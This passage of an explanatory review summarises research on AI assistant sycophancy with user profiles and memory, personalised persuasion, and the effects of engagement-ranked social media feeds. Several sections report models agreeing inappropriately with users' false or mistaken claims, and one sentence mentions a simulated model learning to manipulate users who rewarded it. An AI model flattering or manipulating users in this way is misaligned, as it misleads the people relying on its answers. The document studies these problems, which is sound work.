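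Suppose Ana writes, "I failed two exercises, so I obviously can't learn to program." A reply would pass if it sympathised but explained that two failures prove very little, and fail if it kindly suggested an easier subject. If she correctly writes that her program works, the assistant can agree.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. If it makes the same mistakes whether or not the assistant has a profile, those mistakes shrink the measured difference rather than create one, so an 8% error rate doesn't rule out measuring a difference of a few percentage points.

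### What a profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the messages to 14 models and varied what came before each message. The profile was one paragraph long, and the conversations were about 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. These are the changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone:

| Material before the message | Change (percentage points) |
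|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

The average rate was roughly 22% without a profile, so a matching profile raised it to about 29%. Extra text alone can't explain the increase, because neither another person's profile nor a long technical conversation had the same effect. The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message. That is mildly reassuring for long chats, but an assistant that retrieves a note for every question may keep placing personal details next to the message.

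All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an old and small model, and only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. A developer can therefore give a model a profile without making it much more sycophantic. The user's manner also made a large difference. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it.

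The personas were synthetic and the messages were designed to be tempting, so these figures don't show how often assistants flatter real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real conversations instead. Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 queries each on average. They then gave several models either the conversations or a memory profile drawn from them, and asked for personal advice. A judge model checked whether each answer found any fault with the person asking.

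Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. They also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer them. A more accurate profile may therefore make this mirroring worse.

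How a system builds its memory may also affect how agreeable it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using synthetic conversations in which users revealed misconceptions. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. This may be because a short memory note can keep a user's mistaken belief but leave out the assistant's correction.

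*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61% on a test of excessive personalisation. That range overstates the effect on sycophancy, because three-quarters of the test concerned irrelevant personal remarks and repetition. A model without memories can hardly bring them up at the wrong moment, so it was bound to do well on part of the test. The items about false factual claims are more informative. On these, one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 92 out of 100 without memory to between 52 and 60 with it. Models also gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the user's question, after allowing for length.

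### Adviser or debating opponent

A profile can also help an assistant disagree. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, separate emotional agreement, such as reassurance, from agreement about what is true or what the problem is. They gave nine models questions with and without a description of an invented user. A judge model then compared the two replies. A figure of 50% in this table means that the description made no difference:

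| Task | What the judge compared | Personalised reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

As advisers, the models became warmer but also more likely to question how the user had described the problem. Suppose Ana asks how to stop her flatmate inviting friends over. An assistant that knows she is shy and has exams might suggest that she needs a quiet place to work. That could be a useful challenge, but it could also reflect a stereotype about shy people. In debates, where the models were closer to peers, they conceded more to the user.

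Kelley and Riedl propose that a profile strengthens whatever behaviour the model associates with its role. The results fit this idea but don't prove it, because the advice and debate tasks also differed in subject and format. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change only the role.

They also had one model argue against another for ten rounds. Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not make it change sides significantly more often, but it changed sides more often when the opponent also backed up its arguments with invented personal experience. Some of these changes may be sycophancy, but personal experience can also be evidence, and a good debater should sometimes change its position.

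### How much people want agreement

If people reward agreement, training an assistant on their choices will tend to make it more agreeable, whether or not it has a profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three datasets of human choices between answers and found that people picked the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of all choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

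This is a weak preference for validation, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user stated a fact correctly. But the preference varied widely around the average. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing carefully whom to ask and which examples to use. The result also fits *PRISM-X*, in which tuning on people's choices made models more flattering whether or not the models adapted to each person.

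Language models that developers use as judges can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

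People who talk to an assistant may dislike being challenged even if they say they want accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people each use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, none tailored to the user. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the version told to be objective was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. Two versions told to be more sycophantic were rated no better than the ordinary one, so a company may gain little by adding flattery to a model that already flatters.

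Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a style therefore doesn't protect them from flattery, although nearly half did choose a different assistant.

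### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

That choice came in the last of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 3,075 participants in all. The earlier studies looked at how sycophancy affects people's relationships. In one, participants wanted emotional support more from someone close to them than from AI. In another, people who discussed a problem with a sycophantic assistant felt more emotionally supported than those who used a neutral one. In a third, people who used the sycophantic assistant also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem, though this effect was small (0.18 SD).

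In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely and uncritical approval could therefore do harm.

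At the end, people who used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 SD would put the average member of the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. They were almost as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family.

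Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their relationships. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral assistant but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. The smaller gap statistically accounts for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction, but this doesn't prove that it caused the fall.

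The fall in satisfaction was an exploratory result, although the researchers had registered the measure in advance. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for AI over human advice clearly changed. People did not feel less understood by others, become less intellectually humble or rate themselves significantly more highly. The neutral assistant was unusual because a second step removed validating language from its replies. The difference between the flattering assistant and an ordinary one might be smaller.

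All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and forgot each conversation when it ended, so this is evidence about sycophancy without memory. Participants still felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that memory could strengthen the effect, or make people feel understood even without flattery, but did not test either.

### Five days of relationship advice

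The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about users, instead of how much it flattered them. Its 992 participants talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's assistant knew nothing about them, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a description based on a long intake survey about their personality, life events and hobbies. Both personalised groups felt that the assistant knew them much better.

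Personalisation nevertheless made no significant difference to most of what the researchers set out to measure. Closeness to the assistant and the reported intimacy of the conversations rose at about the same daily rate in all three groups, and people in every group came to see the assistant as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not change how comfortable people felt asking a chatbot for advice or how much they regretted sharing information.

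In a test of over-reliance, participants listed unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the assistant. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on listing plausible uses. The personalised groups did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 SD), which could mean that they relied on the assistant more but still used their judgement.

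Some differences are less certain because the analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons. The amount of personal information people revealed grew faster in the memory group, which averaged 3.3 disclosures per conversation against 3.0 in the group without personalisation. People may therefore tell an assistant with memory more about themselves without noticing. However, both personalised groups were less likely than the control group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

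After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, but people in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that starts out knowing a lot about someone seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation would need a separate test.

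It is easy to credit personalisation with an effect that has another cause, as one early result shows. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the assistant's advice. But the memory group's assistant had no memories to use yet, only instructions about how to personalise its replies, so the wording of those instructions may have caused the difference.

The trial randomly assigned personalisation, but everyone had five conversations, so the changes over time could partly reflect answering the same survey every day. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 SD, so it is better at ruling out large effects of personalisation over five days than small ones, and it could easily have missed one as small as the 0.20 SD that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks.

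### Following advice and changing opinions

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested reliance more directly by having an assistant contradict experts. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that needed flood barriers, and experts recommended a budget for the project's risks. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them through the person's job or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

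Between 54% and 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version of the assistant they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Personalised explanations made no detectable difference to these decisions. In the version without praise or emojis, they made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. They also made its answers about 21 words longer, and the extra references to jobs and hobbies were irrelevant to the budget, so they may have diluted the argument.

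People were therefore quite ready to follow an assistant that knew nothing about them. But the city was fictional, nobody had anything to lose, and there was no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that they were wrong to follow it.

Tailored messages have worked better in some advertising experiments. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for people with different personalities, such as outgoing or reserved. Participants generally preferred advertisements that matched their openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but matching their agreeableness made no difference. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements did not significantly weaken the effect.

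But these participants compared two tailored advertisements, one for each end of a personality trait. An outgoing person might have preferred the outgoing version because it was especially persuasive or because the reserved version put them off. Neither comparison shows how much better a tailored advertisement works than a good general one. Rating an advertisement is also easier than changing one's mind about politics.

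*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of mind directly, by asking almost 77,000 British adults for their views on a political issue before and after they talked to one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons. Others were trained on this information along with details such as age and party, or used a program trained on it to choose between possible replies.

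On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that wanted to mislead voters would therefore gain more from having a model make many dubious factual claims than from tailoring its messages to each voter.

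Other results are mixed, and the comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in the first three, but the fourth added a group that received no personalisation and found no significant difference. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, which tailored messages to people's demographics, also found no gain. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that this does not show that personalised persuasion can't work, and they expect other methods to succeed. A model given information about someone's fears or family history might do better than one given their age and party.

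### Private information and trust

Personalisation may reduce people's trust in a system if they can see what it might reveal, whereas the worry about reliance assumes that people trust a system more when it knows them. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 Americans for personal information, including facts they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat about work or a family holiday.

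The agent had access to all of this information, only the parts the person was willing to share, or none. Among participants who had to approve every message, full access increased privacy concerns by 2.07 points and lowered trust by 0.97 points compared with no access. Removing the sensitive facts largely reversed these effects, so people were not simply objecting to personalisation.

The researchers also varied how much the agent could do alone. Full access did less harm to trust when the agent normally sent its own messages but asked for approval if it detected sensitive information. Participants felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks with this arrangement than when they approved every message. Frequent requests for approval may have made it harder to see which ones mattered. The experiment made the risk obvious, but someone chatting alone with an assistant may hardly think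 about what it remembers.

### Testing memory and flattery together

None of these experiments followed people for months as they used an assistant with the kind of memory that commercial ones now have. The longest lasted three weeks and tested a system without memory, and the DeepMind trial used summaries of at most four earlier conversations. Commercial assistants may draw on years of chats, emails and photographs, and may infer things that the user never told them. People also choose when to use them, and those who are lonely or in distress may use them far more than a trial would require. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate only the few users who rewarded it, and a modest average effect could hide similar harm to a small group.

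Critics worry most about assistants that both remember their users and flatter them, and this combination also needs its own trial. To test whether flattery does more harm when an assistant has memory, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four assistants, with or without memory and with or without extra flattery.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose flattery lowers social satisfaction by 0.20 SD without memory and by 0.40 SD with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. If memory raised the effect only to 0.30 SD, they would need about 12,500 in total. In the three-week trial, about 16% of people with an assistant did not complete all their sessions, and more would probably drop out over six months.

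It would also be hard to justify giving people a deliberately flattering assistant for that long. A company could instead compare its ordinary assistant with one that challenges users more, and turn memory on for a random half of each group. It would need participants' consent and have to ask them about their friendships and decisions, as well as record clicks and return visits.

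## What engagement-based feeds do to their users

Researchers have run longer and larger trials on feeds than on assistants, partly because a browser extension can change what someone sees in a feed without the company's help. Twitter's ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents, while switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram did not change people's politics. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different outcomes and started with different users.

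Satisfaction, wellbeing and public effects are separate outcomes. Satisfaction is whether people get posts they say they want. Wellbeing covers mood, mental health and contentment with life. Public effects are changes in how people see politics and one another, which also affect people who never open the app. A user might enjoy her feed every night even though it makes her sleep less or leads her to despise many of her neighbours.

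### Angry posts that readers did not want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. One version contained the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the other contained the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The second is a chronological feed, the usual baseline in this research, which reflects users' choices of whom to follow but not predictions about what will hold their attention.

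Participants then saw the posts from both lists in random order. They answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
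| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones. But they liked the political posts that the ranking selected less, and these were also the angriest. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so the extra time seems to have brought very little extra satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this result for a feed that appeals to impulse.

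The public effects are less certain, because participants reported how they felt about the other side immediately after reading a post, and such feelings may fade within an hour.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. They then compared the two rankings on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The values in posts from accounts that people followed matched their own moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to their own (−0.15).

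Replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their values. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so posts that provoke arguments can rank highly.

This explanation rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. When they repeated the main study, they again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but Republicans' values very slightly matched the algorithm's choices (0.04).

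### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from participants' answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then made the feed from the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed was bound to do well on satisfaction because the researchers selected posts that participants said they wanted. But it also contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's ranking, and its posts were less partisan.

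The feed could still harm public debate by strengthening echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. It became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings under Twitter's ranking. Twitter's ranking had increased the share of political posts written by opponents, from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%.

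Changing how the feed broke ties removed much of the problem. Posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the original version ordered tied posts at random. When Milli and colleagues favoured the less hostile of two tied posts, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. The improved feed combined a personal preference with a common standard for hostility.

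The experiment could only rearrange 20 posts, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A real platform has millions to choose from, so it could look for civil posts by opponents that a reader would be glad to see.

### Switching the ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed changes opinions over time, which reactions to single posts can't show. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey.

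About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranking on for some people and off for others. These are the effects in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
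| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant. Switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. The shift seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

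The accounts people followed help explain why switching the ranking off did not undo its effects. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Some people who were new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone the user follows, so those activists would still appear if the user switched back. At the end of the study, people who had been moved to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

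The group that started with the ranking was three times as large as the other, so a small sample can't explain why switching the ranking off didn't reverse its effect. Opinions in that group moved by 0.02 SD after the switch, in the conservative direction if anything, and the margin of error rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

The evidence is weaker because people had chosen their original feeds. Those who had picked the chronological one were older, better educated and keener on news. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured. A cleaner test would switch the ranking on for people who had never used it, then switch it off for a random half of them.

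### Rereading the 2020 experiments

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. People used the apps less and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change. Other experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or reduced content from like-minded sources, and political attitudes hardly changed.

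Gauthier and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of switching ranking off. Most participants had used ranked feeds for years, and they still followed any pages and belonged to any groups they had joined because of the ranking. The experiment shows that three months without ranking did not undo any earlier political influence, but it can't show whether ranking had such an influence in the first place.

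Studies in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

The account fits the experiment on like-minded sources less well. That experiment did reduce posts from sources people were already connected to, so it should have weakened those sources' influence on opinion. Perhaps opinions, once formed, last without reinforcement, or perhaps Facebook's ranking had never changed them much. X also carries more politics than most networks, and its algorithm favoured one side, so we can't infer from a 2023 result on X what Facebook's ranking did before 2020.

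On dislike of the other party, the X and Meta experiments agree, since neither found a change.

### Five alternative rankings

A chronological feed is only one alternative to ranking by engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five others on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They recruited 9,386 Americans, whose browser extension rearranged their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each person kept the ordinary rankings or received one of these:

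- Uprank Bridging raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
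- Add News inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which means liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other's. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own side at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. On an index that also covered friendships across party lines, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

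A change of 1.5 points would move a typical person by about one percentile. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the same change would reverse two and a half years of growth. Both figures are correct, but the percentile better shows how little any one person changed.

The effect is also close to the limit of what the trial could detect. The trial had ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would make at least one significant about 40% of the time. The result is more believable because of an earlier experiment, in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ranked hostile political posts lower on X for ten days and narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

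Small effects may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. A simple comparison would need about 22,000 people for an effect of 0.027 SD to be twice its standard error, by the formula given earlier for tutoring trials. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones.

Changing the ranking reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. This suggests that X's existing ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention. X could apparently have reduced hostility between parties without reducing the time users spent on it, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension covered.

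People were slightly less satisfied with their experiences on social media (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be upsetting, and it may have displaced posts that people valued more. Only two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarisation on their own. Add News reduced it by 0.044 SD, and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced it by 0.042 SD. The latter did so without a significant fall in satisfaction, so it looks like the most promising of the five.

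Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write less hostile posts. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes only some readers' feeds can't test it.

### Little sign of a change in wellbeing

Neither of these long trials found a significant effect on wellbeing. On X, switching the ranking on or off made no clear difference to how satisfied people were with their lives. The five alternative rankings did not change participants' mental health either. Milli and colleagues did find that Twitter's ranking made people angrier, sadder and more anxious as they read, but also happier, and these were reactions to single posts.

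Leaving a platform may improve users' wellbeing more than changing how it ranks posts. In the 2018 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Much of the harm may come from the time people spend on a feed, regardless of the order of the posts. Serious harm to a few people could also be lost in the averages. For example, participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops described distressing videos that affected their mood all day.

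### Whether recommendations narrow people's views

Critics often fear that personalised recommendations trap people in a "filter bubble" of content similar to what they have already seen, or lead them down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

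In the first three experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, and two did in the balanced version. Someone choosing at random would stay on the same side for all four choices about 32% of the time with slanted recommendations and 6% with balanced ones. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme.

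The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The first video did influence moderates, so the method could detect at least some changes of opinion.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for 23 minutes on average. The study is good evidence against the idea that a slanted list of videos quickly radicalises most viewers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. On X, opinions shifted over seven weeks, during which people also followed new accounts, and a single session is too short for that. Liu and colleagues also accept that a small group of vulnerable viewers could react differently.

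Other studies suggest that people often seek out extreme videos themselves. Viewers of channels that post these videos tend to be subscribers already, and many arrive through links on other websites. A recommender may still have first introduced some of them to the channel.

### Adding survey answers to the ranking

If clicks are a poor guide to satisfaction, a platform can ask people what they think of a post. But hardly anyone answers surveys, and a feed has to rank every post for every user. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they do get and use it to predict what everyone else would say.

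Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses viewer surveys to help rank short videos. Each day, the company asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. It gives more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. A small model then learns to predict the answers, partly from predictions that the main ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like. Videos with a high predicted match move up the feed a little, and those with a low one move down.

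When the old rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its positive guesses are still wrong. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement can therefore improve together, at least when a feed starts with many videos that people don't care about.

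The survey questions a platform asks affect what it optimises for. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, who also work at Meta, asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video matched people's interests, or was worth their time, made no significant difference.

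They then used the predicted answer, p, to adjust each video's score:

- If p was above 0.76, the video received a fixed bonus.
- If p was below 0.38, it lost β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the penalty.
- Anything in between kept its original score.

With β at 0.5, a video with a p of 0.18 would lose 0.1 points, and one with a p of 0.28 would lose 0.05. In a 14-day test, people clicked "not interested" 2.6% less often and reported fewer posts. The number of sessions per user rose by 0.03%, which was barely significant.

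The fall in complaints suggests that people were somewhat more satisfied. But asking people how likely they are to return measures what the company needs, and a person who can't stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely". A two-week test also doesn't show that people benefit over a year. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues reported that predictions from some platforms' surveys tracked long-term retention and others did not, depending partly on how the questions were worded. They knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's two accounts now provide some, but neither measured wellbeing or political attitudes.

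A platform can also interpret users' behaviour more carefully without asking them anything. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines "tolerance" as continuing with something after realising that it is not interesting. People in two large surveys described it as a common source of wasted time and frustration, yet most systems record it as a success because the person clicked. When a video platform stopped treating such clicks as ordinary signs of interest, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%.

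### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes the week-long campaign mentioned earlier, which ran in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in that person's feed.

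The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2% of the second. But the first group used the app 14.75% more at night, and eight weeks after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers think the system had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment and adjusted when they responded well to the reminders. After the campaign, their feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about current affairs, cars and books.

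The increase clearly lasted, but the reason is less certain. After the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, and the share of games by 3.9%, from about 3.9 to 4.1 videos in every hundred. These changes are small compared with the extra hours of night-time use. People who stayed up late for a week may also have got into the habit.

Both this trial and the one on X suggest that a temporary setting can keep affecting users after it ends. On X, the effect persisted through the accounts people followed. On the video app, it probably persisted through the system's profile of each user, which is harder for the user to see or correct. A platform that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed most of the effect.

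The researchers describe the outcome as a better match between videos and users' tastes, and it was a success by the usual measures of engagement. But the campaign was meant to help people sleep, and the researchers recorded only what users did on the app, not whether they were glad to have stayed up.

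## Do users steer well when they are given the controls?

Advocates of co-design assume that people will use the controls they get, can say what they want, will get what they ask for, and will be better off as a result. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, users may never find a control that works, or a popular control may harm people who use it to ask for things they later regret.

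### How many people use the controls

Many people say they want a different kind of feed. *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, published by the campaign group People v. Big Tech, reports a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. 61% wanted social media companies to stop profiling people's behaviour by default, and 9% opposed the idea. The group commissioned the poll, and the alternative on offer was a feed of things users decide to see, which few people would reject. People who want a better default also may not want to change the settings themselves.

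Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, asked 300 American adults about YouTube's "Not interested" button, which lets users reject a recommended video. Some 44% did not know it existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations. About 46% of the whole group had therefore used the button and about 10% knew of it but had not, so far more people missed out on it through lack of awareness than through lack of interest.

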